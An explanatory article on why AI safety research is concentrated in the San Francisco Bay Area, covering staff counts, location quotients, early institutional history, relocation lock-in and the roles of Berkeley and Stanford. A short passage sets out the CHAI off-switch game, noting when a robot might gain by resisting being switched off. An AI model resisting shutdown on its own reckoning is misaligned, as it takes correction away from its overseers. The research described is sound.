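# Concentration of AI safety research in the San Francisco Bay Area

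## What is concentrated, where, and how it is measured

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). More of it happens in the San Francisco Bay Area than anywhere else. This part of northern California includes San Francisco, the eastern-shore cities of Berkeley and Oakland, and, to the south, the Silicon Valley cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View and San Jose. London has the next largest group of researchers, and smaller groups work in Oxford, Cambridge, Washington, Boston and other cities.

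### Who does the work

Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Some try to get a system to pursue the aims its developers intend (alignment). Others try to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour (evaluation), or look for ways to use a model safely even if it has the wrong aims (control). Governance researchers study the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that could lower the risks from AI.

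Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety teams alongside much larger teams that build the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Nonprofits rely mostly on donations and do research, train newcomers or test the labs' models. Professors run university groups, which are usually small. Governments joined in 2023, when Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute and the United States founded a smaller counterpart.

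The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, mainly governance and advocacy. (One full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time person or two half-time people.) McAleese's earlier estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. For the new estimates, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety.

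### Where the organisations are

Berkeley and San Francisco are on opposite sides of the bay, about 45 minutes apart according to a 2022 guide for newcomers by ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it was an early source of AI safety staff and money.) BART, the regional metro, connects the two cities. Caltrain, a commuter railway, runs south from San Francisco to Palo Alto and Mountain View in roughly an hour. Both towns are further from Berkeley, and the trip by public transport usually involves a change, so a Berkeley researcher who can easily have lunch in San Francisco needs much of the day for a meeting in Mountain View.

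The table shows where the main technical organisations are based as of late 2026. The staff numbers are McAleese's estimates from September 2025 and cover only technical safety work.

| Place | Organisation | What it does | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | METR | Measures what AI models can do unaided | 31 |
| Berkeley | MATS | Trains new researchers under experienced mentors; also runs in London | 20 |
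| Berkeley | Constellation | Runs a shared office and fellowships | 18 |
| Berkeley | FAR.AI | Research nonprofit with its own shared office | 15 |
| Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Research centre at the University of California, Berkeley | 10 |
| Berkeley | Redwood Research | Develops methods of AI control | 10 |
| Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt's group | University research on understanding and testing models | 9 |
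| Berkeley | Palisade Research | Demonstrates hacking and other risky behaviour by AI | 6 |
| Berkeley | Dawn Song's group | University research on AI and computer security | 5 |
| Berkeley | Alignment Research Center | Theoretical work on alignment | 4 |
| Berkeley | Truthful AI | Studies deception and unexpected effects of training | 3 |
| San Francisco | Anthropic | Frontier lab, maker of Claude | 40 |
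| San Francisco | Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| San Francisco | OpenAI | Frontier lab, maker of ChatGPT | 15 |
| San Francisco | Transluce | Nonprofit that builds tools for inspecting models | 15 |
| San Francisco | Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy nonprofit | 5 |
| Stanford, beside Palo Alto | Stanford Center for AI Safety | University research centre | 20 |
| Menlo Park, beside Palo Alto | Meta | Safety team inside its superintelligence division | 5 |

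Several important organisations in the Bay Area do little or no technical safety research, or do most of it elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the oldest organisations in the field, has turned from technical research to advocacy. The AI Futures Project, also in Berkeley, writes forecasts. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has its headquarters in San Francisco. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent its early years in Palo Alto. Google has its headquarters in Mountain View, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London and has staff in Britain, California and other places.

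CoStar reported that the British government's AI safety institute, which then had a team of 30 in London, planned to open a San Francisco office to recruit local engineers and deal directly with the labs.

ES and Vaidehi described Berkeley as the centre of technical alignment work and San Francisco as broader, with more professionals from other fields, the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and several charities and funders. The table still fits that description fairly well. Berkeley has no frontier lab, and its eleven entries, with about 131 staff, are all nonprofits or university groups. San Francisco has about 104 staff, of whom 84 work for three companies. The difference has narrowed a little since the guide came out, because Goodfire and Transluce, which both started in 2024, are based in San Francisco.

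### What share is in the Bay Area?

There is no reliable published figure for the Bay Area's share of technical AI safety staff, but McAleese's table allows a rough estimate because it lists staff by organisation and most of the organisations have a clear location. The eighteen Bay Area entries above total 260 people, or 43% of the 604 at all the technical organisations still active in 2025. The same method gives London about 120 people, or 20%, most of them at the AI Security Institute (50) and Google DeepMind (30).

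The Bay Area's share drops to 27% (18 of 67) when measured by number of organisations. Bay Area organisations average roughly 14 people, compared with roughly 7 elsewhere. Outside the Bay Area, the list includes many professors with a few students, and groups of two or three.

Including non-technical staff, such as those who work on governance, lowers the Bay Area's share further, to about 28% of the field. McAleese's non-technical table lists 489 people, of whom only about 49 (10%) belong to organisations clearly based in the Bay Area. People who want to influence governments tend to live near them. The European AI Office alone accounts for 50 of those listed, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain, for 40.

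All of these numbers are based on where each organization has its headquarters, not where its employees work. Anthropic's London staff are therefore counted in California and Google DeepMind's California staff in London, though these errors partly cancel out. Small startups and partly remote groups with some tie to the Bay Area are a harder problem. They have about 44 technical staff, and counting all of them in the Bay Area would raise its technical share from 43% to 50%. Counting partly remote governance groups there could likewise double the 10% governance share. The field is also so small that METR, with 31 people, accounts for five percentage points of the technical share.

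The safety staff inside the labs matter far more. McAleese counts only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which gives 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, some thirteen times McAleese's figure. The six months between the two counts cannot explain that gap, so they must define "safety" differently. Mentat also complains that the column doesn't define what its total measures.

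Using Olson's lab figures instead of McAleese's raises the technical total to about 892. The Bay Area's share is then between 46% and 65%, depending on how the remaining 170 or so people divide between Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. San Francisco also has at least twice as many safety researchers as Berkeley with Olson's figures, whereas Berkeley has more with McAleese's. Excluding the labs altogether lowers the Bay Area's share to 39%.

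Correcting other errors would lower the share. In the comments on McAleese's analysis, a researcher from CHAI objected that it counts people at AI safety organisations, and so misses the many academics who do safety work without using the label. He also said that Chinese groups were largely absent, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, while the table lists 10. Nobody knows how many people are missing, but as an illustration, if there were 300 more and all of them lived elsewhere, the share would fall from 43% to 29%. The table also overcounts. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there work on the risks in question.

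The best available estimate of the Bay Area's share of technical AI safety research is a little over 40%, and anything from 30% to 60% is defensible. For technical and governance work together, 25% to 40% seems about right if the lab teams are counted narrowly.

Papers would be a better unit in some ways, since they show who produces research, but no one has published a count of AI safety papers by city. Such a count would probably give the Bay Area a lower share, because most safety papers at the large machine learning conferences now come from researchers with no visible tie to a dedicated safety organisation. It would also leave out much of the research done in Berkeley, because many safety researchers publish reports and blog posts instead. There is also no tally of safety funding by the recipient's city, and the funder's address would be a poor substitute, since a San Francisco foundation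 can pay for work in Prague.

Surveys of effective altruists are sometimes used to fill the gap, but they are a poor substitute. In the 2020 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 6.3% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, 5.6% in London and 4.9% in New York. By the *EA Survey 2024*, London had moved into first place, slightly ahead of the Bay Area. The survey's analysis warns against reading such changes as growth or decline, because an energetic local organiser can get many more people to respond. Respondents also include people who work on global poverty or animal welfare and people who only donate. The surveys do show that the wider movement is spread thinly over many cities, and that its AI safety researchers are much more concentrated than its members as a whole.

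### Comparing the field with AI as a whole

A high share may simply reflect the place. The Bay Area has a great deal of AI of every kind, and safety researchers might be there in the same proportion as everyone else in the industry. Economists check for this with the location quotient, a region's share of one activity divided by its share of a wider one:

LQ = (a ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ B)

Here *a* is the number of people in the region who do the activity and *A* is the number in all regions, while *b* and *B* are the same counts for the wider activity. A quotient of 1 means that the region's share of the activity equals its share of the wider activity.

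A location quotient divides a region's share of a field by its share of a comparison workforce, so it means little unless the reader knows which workforce was used. In a hypothetical example, a region has 400 of a research field's 1,000 people (40%) and 20,000 of the surrounding industry's 100,000 workers (20%), which gives a location quotient of 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the region has 2% of the whole national workforce, using that as the comparison instead raises the quotient to 20, even though the field's distribution hasn't changed.

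Published location quotients for AI mostly compare a region with the national average. The property firm JLL, quoted in Commercial Property Executive's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Bay Area CRE* (2025), put the Bay Area's share of American AI talent at 20.2% and its quotient at 9.5. These figures imply that the region has about 2% of whatever total JLL used as its baseline. For the San Jose metropolitan area alone, Bay Area Metro cites a study by the office-listing company CoworkingCafe that put the concentration at more than six times the national average.

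The standard older source is Muro and Liu's *The geography of AI* (2021), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They collected seven measures for 384 American metropolitan areas, including papers at two leading AI conferences, patents, companies, federal grants and job postings, and used a clustering algorithm to group the areas. The Bay Area was in a group of its own, with about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Muro and Liu defined the Bay Area as two metropolitan areas, San Francisco, which includes Berkeley, and San Jose, which includes Palo Alto and Mountain View. A figure for "San Francisco" in another source may therefore leave out half of Silicon Valley.

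Newer figures for people are lower than JLL's 20.2%, presumably because JLL uses a stricter definition of AI talent. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) reports that the Bay Area had 13% of American AI job postings. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) counts 751,000 technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada, and reports that 26% of the Bay Area's technology workers have such skills. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* gives CBRE's total for the region as 375,730 technology workers in 2025. Multiplying that total by 26% gives about 98,000 people, or 13% of the workers with AI skills in the two countries.

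Companies and money are more concentrated than workers. Site Selection sorted a list of the world's 500 most highly valued AI companies by city. San Francisco has 70, Palo Alto 21, Mountain View 11, and San Jose and Santa Clara 10 each, which together make up 24% of the list. According to CBRE, the Bay Area has received 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020. PwC's *Markets to Watch* gives San Francisco roughly 54% of the world total in 2026, though four companies received most of the city's money. Such a figure reflects a few very large funding rounds and is weak evidence of where researchers live.

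A rough location quotient can be calculated for safety research. About 164 of McAleese's 604 technical staff work for organisations clearly based in Europe or Asia. Without them, the Bay Area has 260 of the remaining 440, or 59%. This is a low estimate, because some of the 440 work for remote groups with no fixed location. The region has 13% of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada, which gives a location quotient of about 4.5. Conference papers are a fairer comparison for a research field. The Bay Area accounted for a quarter of those in 2021, which gives a quotient of about 2.4. Both quotients are well above 1, so safety researchers are more concentrated in the Bay Area than AI researchers in general, and the size of the local AI industry cannot by itself explain this.

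## How early institutions settled in the Bay Area and why they stayed

One possible explanation for the extra concentration is a founder effect, in which the first few people and organisations with an unusual interest happened to settle in the Bay Area and others came because they were there. Another is that organisations compared places and chose the Bay Area for something it already had, such as donors, programmers or AI companies.

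If a founder effect explains most of the concentration, the first organisations should have started in the Bay Area or moved there for reasons unrelated to their work. If they instead chose the Bay Area, they should have moved there from elsewhere for reasons that don't apply to most other cities.

### The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

The Bay Area's oldest AI safety organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), moved there from the Atlanta area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to create a "friendly" AI that could improve itself. It became MIRI in 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the move to 2 February 2005, eleven months after the institute announced its first executive director, Tyler Emerson.

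When the institute moved, it told supporters in a news item that being in Silicon Valley should keep it in better contact with donors and help it find staff and collaborators. The AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* quotes the item.

In December 2005 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations to the institute up to $100,000, and by February 2006 other donors had given enough to claim the full match. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors that month and remained an important funder until 2015. The first Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, took place at Stanford University in May 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the summit's co-founders.

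The order of events fits the idea that the move brought in the money, but nobody knows whether Thiel would have given to an institute in Atlanta. Some later donors didn't need the institute to be nearby. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in gifts in the winter of 2010–11. According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first came across the institute through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was publishing online. The institute certainly moved to be near donors, but it is much less clear how much money this brought in.

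The institute also recruited people online to work in California. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning, using essays he had already written for another blog. Its readers could live anywhere, and the rationalist community grew up around it. The institute described the site as a key place to find recruits. In the summer of 2009 it brought fifteen readers together in a large house in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk, according to its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*.

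In late 2012 the institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that the rationality work had been very good at attracting committed researchers but had distracted the institute from AI risk.

CFAR then became a reason to move in its own right. Its 2017 impact report found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. This confirms that people were coming to California because a particular organisation was already there, which is a founder effect. It is poor evidence that moving makes people more effective, since anyone who moves across a continent for a cause was probably already committed to it, and CFAR was assessing its own alumni.

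The choice of Berkeley looks more accidental than the choice of the Bay Area. Around the start of 2011, a LessWrong user asked *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* after reading that the house was moving to Berkeley, and by July 2013 the institute was using the name MIRIBerkeley on Twitter. A wish to be near donors can't explain the choice, since Santa Clara is closer to Silicon Valley's investors. The university, cheaper rooms or the preferences of a few staff may have helped. Berkeley later became the centre of nonprofit technical work.

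### GiveWell and 80,000 Hours

GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, started in New York and moved to San Francisco partly to work closely with one donor couple. In 2011 its founders met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and meant to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one process for handling requests. He gave this close coordination as a reason for the planned move.

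GiveWell completed the move by February 2013 and shared an office with Good Ventures. It had only five full-time employees and one part-time employee, so it had few people to persuade.

GiveWell also hoped to meet other rich people. Supporters had suggested that Silicon Valley's donors were less committed to existing causes than New York's, knew more of one another, and might be more open to GiveWell's way of thinking. GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* from the same month presents this as a hypothesis to test and mentions arguments on both sides. GiveWell decided to move because its network in San Francisco already seemed about as strong as the one on the East Coast, where it had always worked, and because the gain if the hypothesis was right would be much larger than the loss if it was wrong.

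AI safety doesn't appear among these reasons. In May 2012, the month before he announced the partnership with Good Ventures, Karnofsky publicly explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The partnership nevertheless produced one of the largest funders of AI safety. GiveWell Labs, the part of GiveWell that looked beyond proven charities, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It later became independent and is now called Coefficient Giving.

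GiveWell arrived eight years after the institute and did not come to join it. Both wanted to be near people who had made fortunes in technology.

80,000 Hours, a British careers charity that steers graduates towards work on problems such as AI risk, moved to the Bay Area but left in 2019, after about three years. It announced the move in May 2016 and had visas for the whole team by April 2017. By the end of 2018 it had about 13 full-time-equivalent staff, and its priorities for the coming year included relocating to London (80,000 Hours, 2019).

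Of these organisations, only CFAR began in the Bay Area, and it began as part of the institute. Deliberate choice better explains how the institute and GiveWell got there. Atlanta, where the institute was before, never became a centre of AI safety research. The founder effect is a better explanation for what came next: the fellows, CFAR, the people who moved to join CFAR, and the settlement in Berkeley.

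### Did the safety groups or the labs come first?

The Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, moved to the Bay Area almost eleven years before OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in the same city in 2021.

Technology money and technical talent were in the Bay Area before either the safety groups or the labs, and they are enough to explain why both settled there, without assuming that the safety groups drew the labs. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, were already running organisations in California, and a new AI company there could hire from Google, Stanford and hundreds of startups. Anthropic's founders had been working in San Francisco and stayed.

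The safety groups may have influenced the labs' aims more than their locations. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on a 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn at the start of an exchange about the institute's work. Karnofsky later posted the exchange online. So at least one future lab founder knew the safety groups' arguments long before the labs existed.

Oxford offers a rough comparison. Its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI risk among other threats, opened in 2005, the same year the Singularity Institute moved to California. In 2013 Fox thought its research rivalled MIRI's and was in some ways better, and unlike MIRI, it belonged to a famous university. If an early start were enough, Oxford should now be about as large a centre as the Bay Area, but it is far smaller. The Bay Area had the technology fortunes and, from 2015, OpenAI. A comparison of two places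 is weak evidence, particularly as the Oxford institute closed in 2024, but it suggests that Berkeley would also have stayed a small centre without the labs and the money.

Even if the Singularity Institute had never left Atlanta, the AI labs would very likely still be in San Francisco, and a good deal of safety research would have grown up around them. The early groups probably strengthened the concentration, and they are the most likely reason so much of the research is in Berkeley.

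### Lock-in and focal points

The reasons organisations came to the Bay Area don't necessarily explain why they stay. Living there is expensive, and many people who live there for AI safety would rather be somewhere else. Lock-in occurs when each person's best option is to stay because the others stay, even if they would all be better off elsewhere. Someone who stays because they like the area or earn more there is not locked in.

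The economist Brian Arthur studied how firms come to concentrate in one region. In his models, firms choose a region one after another, and each considers both the region's own merits and the benefit of joining the firms already there. Each arrival makes the region more attractive to the next firm, an effect called increasing returns. If the benefit keeps growing as more firms join, one region ends up with nearly all of them. A region with better natural advantages is more likely to win, but the order in which firms happen to arrive also matters, and the winner may not be the region that would have suited everyone best. Deliberate choice and founder effects can therefore both contribute to where firms concentrate.

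A group that wants to leave the Bay Area has to agree on a destination. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without talking. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. An option that each person picks because they expect the others to pick it is called a focal point, or Schelling point. For someone who wants to work among AI safety researchers but doesn't know where those researchers will be in five years, the Bay Area is the obvious guess.

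One commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the Bay Area and Oxford were hubs for largely historical reasons and that a cheaper, more central city might have been a better place to start. But the commenter thought a joint move by the main funders and organisations would take weeks or months of each organisation's entire working time.

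### The arithmetic of leaving

A simple game shows how strong this hold can be. Suppose that 400 people live in a hub, and each gets $10 a month of value, through advice, friendship and job offers, from every other member who lives in the same place. Anyone who leaves saves $1,500 a month in living costs. The dollar amounts are invented, but mingyuan's *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) estimated that the Bay Area's rationalist community had roughly 400 members before the pandemic. It counted about 38 group houses with five people each and assumed that they housed half the community, which gives 380.

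A person who left alone would save $1,500 a month but lose company worth $3,990 (399 × $10), so each person stays. If all 400 moved to the same new place, they would keep one another's company and each save $1,500 a month, and nobody would then want to return alone. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable, so the group can remain where it is even though all its members would be better off moving together.

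The table shows the position of someone still in the hub after some others have moved to the same new place.

| Others who have left | Monthly value of staying | Monthly value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,990 | $1,500 |
| 50 | $3,490 | $2,000 |
| 124 | $2,750 | $2,740 |
| 125 | $2,740 | $2,750 |
| 200 | $1,990 | $3,500 |
| 399 | $0 | $5,490 |

Once 125 people, or 31% of the community, have left, each remaining person does better to follow, and each further departure gives the rest more reason to leave.

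The people who leave first take the risk. If 130 people leave together, each has 129 companions and the $1,500 saving, worth a total of $2,790, which is $1,200 a month less than before. They come out ahead only if others follow. A group that nobody follows needs more than 250 people, or 62.5% of the community, for its members to gain. A group of between 31% and 62.5% is therefore betting that the rest will make the same calculation and leave too.

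Leaving is much easier under the assumption that members of the same community already live in the new place. If 250 of them live there, even someone who moves alone comes out slightly ahead. This may help explain how 80,000 Hours could leave, since London and nearby Oxford already had an established community.

Close colleagues may also be worth far more than distant ones. In a team of 13, for example, each person might value each teammate at $240 a month and each of the other 387 people in the hub at $3. The total is still about $4,000, but if the team leaves together, each member gives up only $1,161 and saves $1,500, so the team can leave without waiting for anyone else.

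The game leaves out pay. Many people, such as programmers who would earn far less in another city, would lose money by leaving, and they stay for reasons unrelated to lock-in. In the game, everyone also wants to move to the same place. When members of the rationalist community discussed moving in 2020, mingyuan built a spreadsheet of places and criteria with nearly 1,500 cells. People were seriously interested in Austin, Ann Arbor, Oxford, Berlin, Prague and several other cities, and no favourite emerged.

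### MIRI's search for a new home, 2020–21

During the pandemic, offices had closed and many people had already scattered, so moving the community together would have been less disruptive than usual. MIRI, which had been in the Bay Area for 15 years, considered leaving.

In the autumn of 2020, MIRI's main options for relocating were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. mingyuan, who worked at MIRI but was writing in a personal capacity, argued against both. mingyuan and some housemates went through everyone they knew and could think of only five people who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. MIRI was also hard to separate from neighbouring organisations, since it shared a senior staff member with CFAR, and LessWrong relied on CFAR for much of its administration. In a rural area MIRI would be the only employer of its kind, so anyone who quit would have to find a new home and new friends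 as well as a new job. A move to Canada would shut out people who couldn't get visas.

mingyuan recommended staying, despite disliking the Bay Area more than most members did, and would probably have moved the whole community to Oxford if a magic wand could do it. This is lock-in in almost its pure form. A person who would prefer another place for everyone advises everyone to stay, because an attempt to move might destroy the community.

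In December 2020, MIRI's leaders were still seriously considering leaving the Bay Area (*MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*), and in May 2021 the institute announced that it would move "with high probability". According to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021), it most wanted a place where researchers could think clearly, which meant a quiet campus close to nature, with at least 20 acres and ideally more than 50, within driving distance of a city. It also wanted affordable housing, stable taxes, and little risk of political violence or of a government hostile to technologists.

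After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had cut its long lists to about 30 places and found two promising properties. One was near Bellingham, a Washington State city of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI was also considering southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno. According to the post, it was about as likely to choose ordinary offices in a city such as Reno as a campus near Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar.

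Readers' objections were mostly about hiring. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from big cities, which could seriously damage MIRI's ability to recruit. People with working partners would be the hardest to attract, since couples can find two jobs most easily in large cities. Someone else replied that Peekskill would be less of a problem if staff could live in New York and commute against the traffic. Another reader complained that MIRI's explanations hardly discussed the harm to recruitment and to the community it would leave behind.

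In late June 2021, MIRI called off the move. Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, gave uncertainty about strategy as the main reason. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) had reported limited progress on the research MIRI's leaders had been most excited about, and they were looking for more promising directions. Borgeson said MIRI did not want to pay a large moving cost based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years.

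The two favourite sites had also lost some of their appeal. Bellingham seemed more isolated than MIRI wanted, and its winters were dark. The area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States, and MIRI was still investigating the risk when it ended the search.

Others have attributed the outcome to lock-in. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, used MIRI's proposed move as an example of how hard it is to shift Schelling points, and added that MIRI had a better chance of succeeding than most. Borgeson's account instead points to MIRI's uncertainty about how many staff it would have and what they would be working on, which would be a good reason to put off buying a campus even for an organisation with no local community to leave. MIRI also planned to rely less on its Berkeley office over the following year and expected some staff to live elsewhere, which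 would be odd if the people nearby were what kept it there.

Community ties may still have played a part in MIRI's decision to stay. Borgeson had read the objections and called them important input, and the worry about isolation in Bellingham was partly about losing contact with other people. But MIRI came close to leaving even though one of its employees had warned that almost nobody would follow, so its decision is weak evidence for lock-in. The wish for a magic wand that mingyuan expressed is better evidence, though it comes from one person.

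The labs have since made the Bay Area harder to leave, but they have also made "lock-in" a less accurate name for the situation. In the game, a group that leaves people behind gains only if it has more than 250 members. If 150 of the 400 work for companies that will not move, the other 250 can't gain by leaving, even if they all move to the same place on the same day. They are no longer trapped, because they have no better arrangement to coordinate on. In 2020, a commenter on mingyuan's post took it for granted that OpenAI would not move to Boston, and San Francisco's labs now employ far more safety researchers than they did then.

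## UC Berkeley and Stanford as academic anchors

An academic anchor stays in one place, trains people for a field and gives the field standing that newer organisations lack. UC Berkeley and Stanford, the Bay Area's two leading universities, clearly meet the first condition, as they are even less likely to move than the area's labs. It is less clear that they trained many AI safety researchers or made the subject respectable, or that the work would be happening elsewhere if they hadn't.

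### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986, fourteen years before the Singularity Institute existed. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,300 universities use, according to *Our People* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell launched CHAI in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy.

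Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) that successful attempts to build a new field very often include new academic centres. They hoped this one would attract researchers and establish AI safety within mainstream AI. They thought Russell was more focused on reducing AI risks than any other mainstream academic of his seniority they knew of. He had about $2.1 million in other grants, part of it spread over ten years, but most was already committed, and staff understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding.

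CHAI is in Berkeley because Russell already worked there, and it exists largely because a funder across the bay paid for it. Four of its eight founding investigators were at other universities, two at Cornell and two at Michigan.

Russell estimated that CHAI could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, an average of $2.4 million a year. CHAI has had other donors too, but it is still small. Even the higher of its two staff counts for 2025, 18 technical researchers, is well below METR's 31.

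Its best-known research concerns machines that don't know exactly what people want. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his advisers described a game in which a robot must work out a person's goals while helping to achieve them. A year later they used a similar game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0. If it waits, and the owner knows the plan's value and switches the robot off when the plan is bad, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Waiting gains it nothing if it is certain that the plan is good, and may lead to a worse result if the owner has poor judgement.

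CHAI also does experimental work. One group, which included Russell and his student Adam Gleave, found a strategy that beats Go programs stronger than any human player, though no human would fall for it. *Progress Report* (Russell 2023) records 32 papers published by CHAI's students in the year to April 2023, the most recent year with a public report. Four students completed doctorates that year.

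Russell has also given the field some of the standing that Open Philanthropy hoped for. In the first five months of 2023, he met officials at 10 Downing Street and the US State Department, as well as senators' staff. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). But a respected Berkeley professor also makes the subject easier to take seriously in Toronto or Paris, so this standing gives few people a reason to move to Berkeley.

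### Where Berkeley's researchers went

Training has had a more local effect. CHAI's alumni list includes fifteen people who did doctoral work at Berkeley. The table shows their listed employers, though some listings are probably out of date.

| Type of employer | Alumni |
|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofit | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
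| Frontier lab | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
| University | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Other company | Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

All five people at safety nonprofits chose organisations based in Berkeley or San Francisco. At least nine of the fifteen people in the table went to Bay Area employers.

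Two of them started organisations in 2022. Gleave founded FAR.AI with Karl Berzins that July, before finishing his doctorate. By December 2023 it had a team of 12 and had produced 13 academic papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco after completing his doctorate, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. In 2023 the nonprofit published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of experts and public figures signed.

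Berkeley's contribution goes beyond Russell's own group. Hendrycks's advisers, for example, were Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*. Steinhardt works on making machine learning reliable and on overseeing systems too large for one person to check, and Song specialises in computer security. Both are CHAI affiliates with their own groups. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, also has a Berkeley doctorate, in theoretical computer science. METR began as that centre's evaluation project.

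Professors have also moved to labs and nonprofits. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce in 2024. Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel were both founding investigators at CHAI. Dragan went to Google DeepMind to lead work on safety and alignment, and Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Professors can keep a university post while doing some of these jobs, so the university doesn't always lose them.

### Stanford's centres and what they call safety

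On paper, Stanford has the larger safety centre. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists three co-directors, at least 16 affiliated professors in seven departments, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students. Companies can join for $50,000 to $300,000 a year, and those that pay at least $150,000 get help with recruiting. Members can give extra money and ask that it go to a particular topic or professor, but the centre makes the results public. Its sponsors have included the National Science Foundation, Ford, Siemens and Open Philanthropy.

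Much of this work concerns safety in an older engineering sense, keeping self-driving cars, aircraft, surgical robots and power grids from failing. Two of the centre's co-directors are professors of aeronautics and astronautics. The third, Clark Barrett, works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers specified. Researchers at the centre also study large language models and human oversight of AI, which is closer to the work of METR or Redwood Research.

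McAleese counted 20 people at the centre as technical AI safety staff. Excluding all of them would lower the Bay Area's share of the field only from 43% to 41%, but it would leave Stanford with no entry in the table of main organisations.

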